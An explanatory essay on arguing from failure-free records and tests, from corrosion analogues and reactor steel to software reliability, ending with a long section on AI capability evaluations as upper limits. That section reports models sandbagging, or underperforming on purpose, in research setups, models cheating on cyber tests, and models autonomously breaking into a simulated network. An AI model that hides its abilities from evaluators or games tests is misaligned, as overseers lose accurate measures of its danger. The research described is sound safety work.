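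The bias is smaller for thick objects of known age. The cannon lost only about 47 µm in 310 years. Divers would still have found it if it had lost a hundred times as much, so they did not find it only because it corroded slowly.

Soldiers buried the Inchtuthil nails together, so archaeologists could compare badly corroded nails with well-preserved ones from the same pit. But excavators would be less likely to notice a hoard that had rusted away completely, so this pit may have preserved iron unusually well.

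An uncertain burial history can bias estimates of corrosion rates in either direction. The Devon copper spent most of its life deep underground, away from oxygen, and much of its corrosion may have happened after the rock rose towards the surface. If so, its average rate is far below its rate in that more corrosive period. The cannon was only partly buried in the seabed and probably had more oxygen around it than a canister will have after the first few years. Applying its rate to a canister is therefore more likely to overestimate corrosion, which is the safer error.

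The materials also differ from those in a repository. The cannon is about 96 per cent copper and contains tin, while SKB specifies copper at least 99.99 per cent pure with a little added phosphorus. Native copper may be purer than the cannon, but it has no welds. Spent fuel has never heated or irradiated any of these objects. Roman and volcanic glass contain almost none of the boron that manufacturers add to waste glass.

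Native copper does not settle the dispute over whether oxygen-free water corrodes copper. The reaction Hultquist reported would stop once hydrogen had built up, so copper could survive in rock that trapped the hydrogen.

The Roman glass shows how researchers can test a model against an analogue. French scientists measured how such glass dissolves in the laboratory, built a model from the results and used it to calculate 1,800 years of alteration in seawater. The calculation agreed well with the altered layers in the wreck's glass. This comparison could have shown that the model was wrong, which a search for intact old objects could not. The result supports using short experiments to predict how cracked glass alters over centuries, but waste glass compositions still need their own tests.

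### Why stainless steel and titanium have no such record

No ancient objects are made of stainless steel, titanium or Alloy 22. Stainless steel dates from the early twentieth century, and titanium became a commercial metal only around 1950. The older metals available for comparison have different protective films. Josephinite, a natural nickel-iron metal from Oregon, lacks the chromium that protects Alloy 22. The iron pillar in Delhi has resisted rust for about 1,600 years, but its film contains phosphate and it stands in the open air.

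This lack of old examples influenced the choice of metal in Canada. In the 1990s the government-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited based its safety assessment on titanium containers. According to the *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction*, scientific reviewers doubted that anyone could reliably predict crevice corrosion in titanium. They had more confidence in copper, partly because natural and archaeological examples of it existed.

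An alloy without analogues may still be more durable than copper in some waters, but its developers have less evidence to show it. They have to predict how long a film will last, and nobody has observed such a film for more than about a century. Canada now plans to use steel containers with a copper coating.

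## Service records and operation without failure

There are no ancient objects made of stainless steel or titanium, but equipment already in use builds up a service record. Engineers can test steel samples from a working reactor, or count the hours a flight computer has run without failing. A clean record may mean that the equipment is safe, that a slow process has not finished, or that the conditions that would cause a failure have not yet arisen.

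### Steel samples inside a reactor

The steel vessel around a reactor core must not break, because the emergency cooling system could not keep the core cool if it did. The steel is tough when warm and brittle when cold, and neutrons from the core slowly raise the temperature below which it becomes brittle. If an old vessel cooled too far while still under pressure, an existing crack could suddenly spread. Operators therefore keep the vessel above a minimum temperature at each pressure, and must raise that minimum as the steel ages.

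To track the damage, engineers place capsules of similar steel between the core and the vessel wall before the plant starts up. The capsules are closer to the core than the wall is, so they receive neutrons faster. If a capsule receives them three times as fast as the wall, its steel reaches the wall's 60-year dose in 20 years. Engineers remove capsules at intervals, break the samples with a swinging hammer and measure how far the transition temperature has risen. This accelerated test has a small acceleration factor and takes place in the same reactor, at nearly the same temperature as the wall. Research reactors can deliver the dose much faster, and a draft method from Westinghouse (2021) describes their results as typically representative or conservative.

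Each plant has only a few capsules, so engineers also use a general formula from the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.99, Revision 2, of 1988:

rise in transition temperature = C × f^(0.28 − 0.1 log₁₀ f).

C depends on the copper and nickel in the steel, and f is the neutron dose in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre. When the dose increases from 3 to 10 units, the predicted rise grows by only 17 per cent. Above 25 units the predicted rise starts to shrink, which would mean that further neutrons repair the steel. The NRC fitted the curve to 177 measurements and now calls its flattening at high doses non-physical.

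*Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* (Rudland, Hiser and colleagues, 2022) compared the formula with a much larger set of samples from American and foreign reactors. The formula begins to underpredict the damage at a dose of about 3 units, and the error becomes statistically significant at 6. The underprediction is clear for plates and forgings, but there are too few high-dose measurements on welds to tell whether it occurs there too. About 19 per cent of all measurements fell more than two of the guide's standard deviations from the prediction, when about 5 per cent would be expected.

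Rudland and colleagues used a newer ASTM formula, which fits the high-dose data better, to estimate the error at individual plants. They applied both formulas to about 200 steels from 21 reactors, most of them with high doses.

| Case | Largest underestimate |
|---|---|
| Any steel, at the vessel's inner surface | About 120 °F |
| Plate or forging that sets a plant's limits | About 60 °F |
| Weld that sets a plant's limits | About 40 °F |
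| Plant with reassuring samples from low doses only | Up to 180 °F |

The guide's margin for uncertainty is often only 34 °F for plates and forgings. For many welds at doses below 4 units, the old formula errs on the safe side. The formula is therefore conservative over only part of its range, and plants move towards the non-conservative part as they age. Rudland and colleagues expect 60 per cent of American pressurised-water reactors to pass 3 units within 80 years of operation, and 25 per cent to pass 6.

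### Samples that nobody tests

Testing the capsules could reveal the error at each plant, but operators may postpone it. The NRC's rules rely on a 1982 standard, written for plants that would run for 40 years, which allows operators to remove the last capsule and store it untested. Some operators have postponed testing a capsule from the 40-year dose to the 60-year dose, and then to the 80-year dose. At one plant approved for 80 years, the latest results cover about 25 years of operation.

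Early results can make the prediction worse. Operators fit the guide's curve to their own samples, which scales the curve up or down but leaves its shape unchanged. If the early samples are less brittle than predicted, the operator lowers the whole curve and then uses it to make predictions in the range where it flattens. In one example from Rudland and colleagues, a plant's extrapolation could be 50 to 150 °F too low at a dose of 10 units. An error of that size could make the calculated chance of failure more than 100 times higher.

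Rudland and colleagues did not find that any vessel was unsafe. For accidents in which cold water suddenly chills a hot vessel, they estimated that the chance of a crack through the wall was below one in a million a year at each of the 21 reactors. They expected the risk from normal cooling to be below that level too, but the actual risk could vary between plants by several orders of magnitude. They concluded that the formula and the missing samples together reduce the safety margin.

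The correction has been slow. The NRC had drafted a third revision of the guide by December 2007, when it obtained an outside review (Was, 2007, *Review of Technical Basis for Revision of Regulatory Guide 1.99*), but the 1988 version stayed in force. The staff proposed new rules in March 2022. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2025), the three commissioners voted between April 2024 and July 2025 and issued their decision on 15 July 2025. They told the staff to require more capsule tests in long-term operation and to correct the dose curve for high-dose steels.

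The NRC's white paper on the subject, *Potential Changes to Embrittlement And Surveillance Requirements For High-Fluence Nuclear Power Plants*, came out in June 2026. Two weeks later, Poehler's *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking* (2026) reported that the rule still had no schedule. The commission had asked the staff to explore using AI to analyse the existing data. That may produce a better curve, but the data lack high-dose measurements. An industry programme is expected to supply 27 more after 2028.

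### Alloy 600 and an early warning

Alloy 600's clean service record made it easier to dismiss a process that most engineers did not expect, whereas capsules help with one they already expect. Reactor designers chose this nickel alloy for the thin tubes in steam generators, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water, because it resisted the chloride that had cracked stainless steel tubes.

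In 1959 Henri Coriou and colleagues at the French atomic energy commission reported that stressed samples of Alloy 600 cracked after months in pure water at 350 °C. Other laboratories often saw no cracks, or saw them only when the water contained oxygen or lead, and many specialists blamed impurities for Coriou's result. Meanwhile, nuclear plants using the alloy ran for years without this kind of cracking.

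In the early 1970s, tubes began to crack on the side that touched the clean reactor water. Vessel parts made of the same alloy later cracked too, including a nozzle that leaked at Bugey in France in 1991. At Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, workers found that acidic water from a cracked nozzle had corroded through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless lining to hold the pressure.

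The Arrhenius formula helps explain the delay. With an activation energy of 2 electronvolts, a plausible value for this cracking, a year at 350 °C is equivalent to about nine years at a plant temperature of 315 °C. Plants would have run for several years without cracks whether or not Coriou was right, so their early record was hardly evidence against his warning. Manufacturers now make the tubes from Alloy 690, which contains about twice as much chromium as the earlier alloy.

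### The 3/n rule

If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, engineers can calculate how much a clean record shows. Let the rate be λ failures per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 hours without failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit rises to 4.6 per 1,000 hours. The same calculation works for separate trials. When all 30 electronic units survived their test, engineers could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 10 per cent of such units would fail.

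A common target in civil aviation is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. To demonstrate this with the 3/n rule, engineers would need 3 × 10⁹ hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. The target is not absurdly strict, because 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*). That chance implies about 100 million flight hours. Even if the fleet flew all of them without a failure, by which time the aircraft would be ready for retirement, the bound would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 30 times the target.

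### Why software tests cannot reach one in a billion

Software does not wear out. A faulty program fails every time the circumstances that trigger the fault recur, but nobody knows in advance what those circumstances are or when they will arise. Its failures therefore look random, and the 3/n rule applies if each input is as likely in testing as it will be in use.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined ways to shorten reliability testing. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They could rarely afford more than ten copies.

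Testing faster than real time helps only if the system makes few decisions. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing, but a flight-control system that receives ten a second would need 1.1 million years. The approach therefore suits systems that seldom have to act, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown.

Programmers also fix faults as they find them, and statistical models can extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and removing it helps less.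 In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Mechanical engineers can gain confidence in a part by overloading it, because a part that survives a heavy load will usually survive a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning generally doesn't apply to software. Programs fail on particular combinations of inputs, and no single change to the test conditions makes all of those combinations more likely.

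### Voting between separate programs

Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the result that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, this gives about one system failure in 100 million hours. Under these assumptions, engineers could support that figure by testing each version to a much lower standard.

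The calculation holds only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli estimate that otherwise the same three programs could have a chance of failure anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent per hour. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one team's program gets an input wrong, another team's program is more likely to get it wrong too.

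Butler and Finelli also show that testing cannot establish independence at the level required. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92 per cent chance of producing no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

### Evidence from outside the test

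A clean record supports a stronger claim if there were already good reasons to trust the system. Bayesian statistics expresses those reasons as a prior belief and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with no useful prior belief who sees t₀ hours without failure. The chance of another t hours without failure is then

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

The observer should therefore give the system a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. The observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure to expect a median of a billion more.

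The reputation of a development method adds little assurance. If ten earlier projects all succeeded and nothing else is known, the same approach gives the next project an 11 in 12 chance of success. Mathematical proof can contribute more. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought no practical software problem was simple and well understood enough for proof to give almost complete assurance. Since then, researchers have proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification. But as Littlewood and Strigini noted, a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

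The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote gives no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could justify one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but notes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

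More modest targets are achievable. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In the early 1990s, the designers of Britain's Sizewell B reactor wanted to claim that its main protection software would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The target was modest, but experts still could not agree on it. The evidence proved too weak, so the designers relied more on a simpler hardware backup, and the regulator accepted a figure of one in 1,000 for the software. Later tests supported that figure with high confidence.

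In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out when a form of informal reasoning used at the time is valid. Experts were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, so a claim of 10⁻³ seemed safe enough to treat as certain.

Suppose an expert is confident to degree 1 − x that the probability of failure on a demand is at most y, and will say nothing more. Many sets of beliefs fit this statement. In the most pessimistic, the probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

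(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

No other belief that fits the expert's statement gives a higher figure. A claim of 10⁻³ with y = 10⁻⁴ requires the doubt, x, to be at most 0.0009, so the expert has to be at least 99.91 per cent confident. With the same y, an expert who is 99 per cent confident can claim only about 0.0101, almost all of which comes from the doubt. Bishop and colleagues concede that this is too strict to be useful by itself.

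The result improves quickly once the system has worked a few times, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. After n successes, the worst remaining possibility is a system with a probability of failure of roughly 1/n per demand, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the system could have passed the test. For example, a system that fails on average once in 50 demands has a 36 per cent chance of passing 50 in a row. When x is small, this possibility adds only about x ÷ (2.7n) to y.

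The table gives worst-case probabilities that Bishop and colleagues calculated for y = 0.0005. In the last column, the expert is also 50 per cent confident that the software has no faults.

| Demands without failure | 90% confident | 99% confident | 99% confident, with 50% for no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0030 | 0.0028 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
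| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 | 0.00028 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

In the first two columns of results, the figure cannot fall below 0.0005, however long the system runs, because the pessimistic belief assigns no probability to values below y. Allowing for the possibility that the software is perfect removes this limit. Bishop and colleagues think an expert might reasonably allow for that possibility in a simple program supported by some formal proof.

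The method relies on the expert's confidence in place of much of the testing. If an expert is 99 per cent confident of 10⁻⁴, four successful demands are enough to support a claim of 10⁻³. At 90 per cent confidence, the same claim needs about 44, and the 3/n rule, which uses no prior belief, requires about 3,000. The calculation is conservative given the expert's stated confidence, but it cannot show that the confidence was justified. Bishop and colleagues also warn that the worst-case belief for the next demand is generally not the worst case for another measure, such as the chance of completing a lifetime of demands without failure.

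### Driverless cars

The 3/n rule also applies to automated vehicles. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe. The rule gives the same figure, since 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) is about 275 million.

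In 2019 Strigini and other researchers adapted conservative Bayesian inference to road testing. As an illustration, suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident beforehand that the cars cause at most 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. In the worst case, the good cars are exactly that safe, and the bad ones are only just worse than human drivers, which makes them as hard as possible to detect. After n miles without a death, the odds in favour of the good cars rise from 9 to 1 to

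9 × e^(0.99 × 10⁻⁸ × n) to 1.

The odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent, after about 75 million miles. The prior confidence reduces the miles needed by 200 million, so it needs its own evidence, for instance from the cars' design or from simulation.

Companies can now drive such distances. Waymo passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025. But developers keep changing the software, so strictly speaking, the miles were driven by many different systems. To add them together, an assessor has to argue that each update left the cars at least as safe as before.

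*Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, models how failure-free operation should raise the probability that a simple program will never fail in a given environment. A 2020 method by Bishop and Povyakalo, listed among the *research papers* of the British safety consultancy Adelard, derives a bound for a whole system from failure-free tests of its components. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini have also studied cautious expansion, in which a small fleet runs first and each safe period justifies a somewhat larger one. Claims about the near future need much less evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives even an observer with no prior belief 91 per cent confidence that a system that has run without failure will continue to do so for another tenth of that time.

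### When future use differs from past use

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble past use. Ageing breaks this assumption even if nothing else changes. The first Comet lost to fatigue had flown nearly 1,300 times. The 3/n rule would have put its chance of failing on the next flight below about 1 in 430, but each flight had weakened the metal.

Software does not wear out, but it can fail when people put it to a new use. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried navigation software from Ariane 4, where it had worked without trouble. On its first launch, in June 1996, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 had. A number became too large for the space reserved for it, both navigation computers shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Ariane 4's record was genuine, but none of its flights had tested the program at such speeds.

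To include doubt about the assumption in the calculation, Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that it holds and, to be conservative, supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. If x is the chance that future use will differ in some important way, and y is the bound from the past record, the combined bound is again x + y − xy. An engineer who has a bound of 10⁻⁹ but is only 99 per cent sure that conditions will stay the same can claim a bound no lower than about 1 in 100. More failure-free hours under the old conditions would lower y but leave x unchanged.

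## Capability tests used as upper limits on what an AI system can do

A new AI model has no service record. Before releasing it, the developer has to judge whether people could use it to cause a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, or whether it could cause one by itself. The simplest argument for release, called an inability argument, is that the model can do neither. To support this argument, developers use capability tests to set an upper limit on what the model can do, much as engineers use a corrosion model to set an upper limit on how much copper a canister will lose.

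### The argument as a chain

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave an early general statement of the argument. The claim is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if its developer removed every restriction. It depends on five links:

1. A red team, meaning specialists who think like attackers, lists the ways in which people or the system itself could cause the harm. The team has to be about as good at this as real attackers.
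2. The team chooses proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which a system would have to manage before it could carry out the harmful plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks.
4. The testers' elicitation was adequate, so the failure was not due to poor prompts, missing tools or too little training.
5. The system will not gain the missing ability later, while it is in use.

Nobody can safely test whether a system can help someone make a biological weapon. Testers might instead ask it questions about weapon development and treat a score above 50 per cent as a warning.

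Later that year, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the chain for cyberattacks. Several of them worked at the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). Their main example is a technically minded non-expert who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden string of characters. The inability claim holds if the non-expert, with the model's help, scores below a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker. To set that threshold, testers must measure how well both groups do without the model.

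Developers can make each link conservative, but each can still fail in the other direction.

| Link | Choice meant to err on the safe side | How testers could still underestimate the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful routes | Test the easiest routes, because a system that cannot manage them should not manage harder ones | An attacker uses a route that nobody listed |
| Proxy tasks | Use tasks easier than a real attack, and low thresholds | The model lacks a skill that the puzzle needs but the attack does not |
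| Failure | Switch off the model's safeguards and leave out human defenders | Markers reject correct answers |
| Elicitation | Provide tools, try many prompts and train the model for the harmful task | Attackers have better data or more money |
| Later improvement | Require a wide gap between the score and the dangerous level | New methods close the gap sooner than expected |

Goemans and colleagues assume some claims without evidence, including that they have identified every important cause of weak elicitation. They also do not use capability tests to rule out new kinds of attack, because testers cannot design a proxy for an attack nobody has imagined. The developer would watch for such attacks after release and withdraw the model if necessary.

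The template treats each claim as either true or false, although Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities in future. If a developer is 90 per cent sure of each of the five links and the doubts are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Without independence, it could be as low as 50 per cent. Bishop and colleagues cautiously assumed that a system always fails if the expert is wrong. An equally cautious assessor would assume that any broken link leads to a catastrophe, although it may not. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. To reach that figure under the cautious assumption, the developer would have to be 99.98 per cent sure of every link.

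### A test score is a lower limit

Let Y be the most that a system can do, S its score in a test, and L the level at which it becomes dangerous. The developer wants to show that Y is below L. But a system that solves a task fairly has shown that it can do at least that much, so the test establishes only that S ≤ Y. To turn the score into an upper limit, the developer has to add a buffer, b, for ability that the test did not bring out:

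Y ≤ S + b ≤ L.

As with a corrosion model, the first inequality is the hard one to support, and the score alone provides no evidence for it.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that present methods cannot establish an upper limit on an AI system's capabilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited all of them. Its main example is a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5 per cent of them, a score that understated its ability at least fourteenfold. When researchers at Project Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

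The number of attempts matters even if nobody improves the scaffolding. If a model fails a task 12 times in a row, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule lets testers be 95 per cent confident only that its chance of success is below 22 per cent per attempt. An attacker who ran a model with a 22 per cent chance 20 times would have about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A model may succeed only occasionally at first. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's earlier simulated network attack, did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. If its chance of success was 30 per cent per attempt, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing only failures.

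Testers also limit how much computing an AI agent may use on a task. AISI has found that raising these limits changes both the agent's measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve.

Mistakes in marking can also lower a score. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got 49 of the final answers right. The markers at first rejected several of these answers and accepted them only after the model found errors in the human solutions. If four correct answers had stayed marked wrong, the score would have been 90 per cent instead of 98.

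Nobody was using that physics test to argue that a model was safe. In a test of dangerous ability, the same mistake would be non-conservative because it would understate what the model can do, and it is more likely when models are more capable than the people who write the answers. Giving credit for a cheated answer overstates the skill being measured instead, which is conservative when the claim is that a model lacks that skill. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber tests.

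### Training a model to do its worst

The usual reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that testers can go beyond prompting the model and fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of people doing the proxy task. Clymer and colleagues call this the gold standard for inability arguments. If a model still fails after training on good demonstrations, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least in the way the demonstrations show.

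They also list reasons why training on examples might not be enough. There may be too few examples, the training may go wrong, or the model may be able to do the task by a method that the examples do not contain. Barnett and Thiergart add that people cannot demonstrate a skill they do not have. For example, training a system on known classes of software flaw would not reveal that it could find a new class.

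For misuse, a capability test can serve as an upper limit if the testers get more out of the model than any attacker will, even if they do not discover everything it can do. Testers may have an advantage because they can use a version without safety training and fine-tune it as they like. They are likely to outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a state with secret collections of software flaws. They lose most of their advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the developer publishes them.

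OpenAI faced the second situation in August 2025, when it was preparing to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges. The trained versions still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. This result contributed to the decision to publish.

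The study gives a much better estimate of Y than a test of the unmodified model would. The estimate is a sound upper limit for attackers with less skill, data and money than OpenAI had that summer. But OpenAI cannot recall published weights, and later attackers will have better training methods. The comparison also depends on earlier tests of o3. If those tests understated what o3 could do, gpt-oss could be less capable than o3 and still be dangerous.

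### Looking for hidden ability

Poor elicitation is usually accidental, but a system might also perform badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of this. To find out whether testers could deal with sandbagging, researchers had to build models that sandbag.

That year Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough, and training on one kind of task could unlock the ability on others. Without demonstrations, rewarding the model for better answers often worked, but less reliably.

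AISI ran a harder version in 2025, as an auditing game between two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained some of them to sandbag, or underperform, under certain conditions. The blue team had to identify which ones. AISI evaluated ten detection methods, and the blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others.

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Studying the model's answers | Failed when the model imitated a weaker one well |
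| Probes, which look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity | More promising, but other behaviour that the red team had trained into the models could mislead them |
| Prompting the model to do better | Unreliable |
| Further training on the test task | Consistently restored full performance, even with a single correct demonstration |

Training was a poor way to detect sandbagging because it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. A developer who wants an upper limit on how dangerous a model could become can still use its score after training, whether training revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one.

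The result is encouraging for tasks that people can demonstrate. But the red team used training to create the sandbagging, and more training may remove it more easily than it would remove a strategy that a model developed by itself. Clymer and colleagues mention that a sufficiently advanced system might deliberately resist fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues reply that this would require a sudden jump in ability, which developers could watch for by tracking how each model generation improves.

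METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release (*Progress Report*, 2025). It used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning, and the review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading. The review would miss a plan that the model did not write down, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

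### How large a safety buffer has to be

Clymer and colleagues accept that elicitation will never be perfect, so they ask for a margin of safety. Testers measure it by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task and finding the hardest one it can complete. A model that narrowly fails the real task has almost no margin. Their example of a comfortable margin is GPT-2, a 2019 model so weak that no plausible scaffolding would enable it to cause a catastrophe.

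Using a capability test as an upper limit works only if tasks that are easier for people are also easier for the model. The results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, give some reason to doubt this. Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
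| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and the older model did no better on easy ones. Chance may explain some of this, but a tester who saw GPT-5.6 Sol fail most of the easy challenges could not have concluded that it would do even worse on the hard ones. A corrosion rate that peaks in the middle of a range poses the same problem.

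Developers also use buffers to decide when to test again. They look for a precursor, a lesser ability that should appear before the dangerous one. As long as a model lacks the precursor, they assume they can safely continue development until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart write that early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks explicitly relied on such a buffer, but object that the gap between the two abilities may be smaller than expected, or that one improvement may bring both at once.

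The size of the gap in months depends on the speed of progress, which testers have underestimated. AISI measures the longest cyber tasks that models can complete with a given reliability, where a task's length is the time it takes a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and later models exceeded its projections again. If a developer tests every six months and leaves a buffer of one doubling, the buffer would last until the next test at the first rate, but at the second a model could cross the dangerous level more than a month before the next test.

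### The test network that no model was expected to break

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network intended as its hardest hacking test. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test network with three separate groups of Windows systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated machine for administrators. Unlike earlier test networks, it did not contain a deliberate route in. The model began on a machine connected to the network, without a password for it. AISI gave the model no guidance beyond its goal, which was to recover the coded form of the chief administrator's password in the research group.

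GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In December 2026, AISI announced that two newer OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools, abilities that testers would have struggled to demonstrate in training examples.

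GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence of what that model could not do with the tools and budget that AISI gave it. Anyone who had used them to argue that AI could not break into a well-defended network by itself would have had to withdraw that claim for the strongest models.

Several features made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. These features make a success less alarming, but they are conservative for a claim of inability, because failing an easier test is stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability. However, AISI noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could all have improved the results, which it described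 as the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits.

GPT-6.2 Astra already had a large budget on Zero Energy, where its median run used 73.1 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). AISI's February estimate of the doubling time used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, though on different tasks. The same limit on Zero Energy would have stopped a median run after about 3 per cent of its tokens, and the model would have appeared unable to do the task.

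The choice of proxy would have mattered just as much. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, yet took control of Zero Energy in every completed run. A developer who used only the Elite challenges could have reported that the model failed. When reasonable proxies give different results, the conservative choice is the one on which the model does best.

### From inability to safeguards

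Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as AI systems became more capable. They rated these arguments strong for weak systems but poor for more capable ones, because a system that could do half of all mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Developers would then need to argue that the restrictions around a system prevent it from causing a catastrophe, which is called a control argument. Later they would need to argue that the system can be trusted to behave well, or rely on the judgement of other AI systems that had earned such trust.

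OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking covers a model that can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. While still testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level, and it strengthened its safeguards and security in response. It based the assessment on automated benchmarks and expert judgement.

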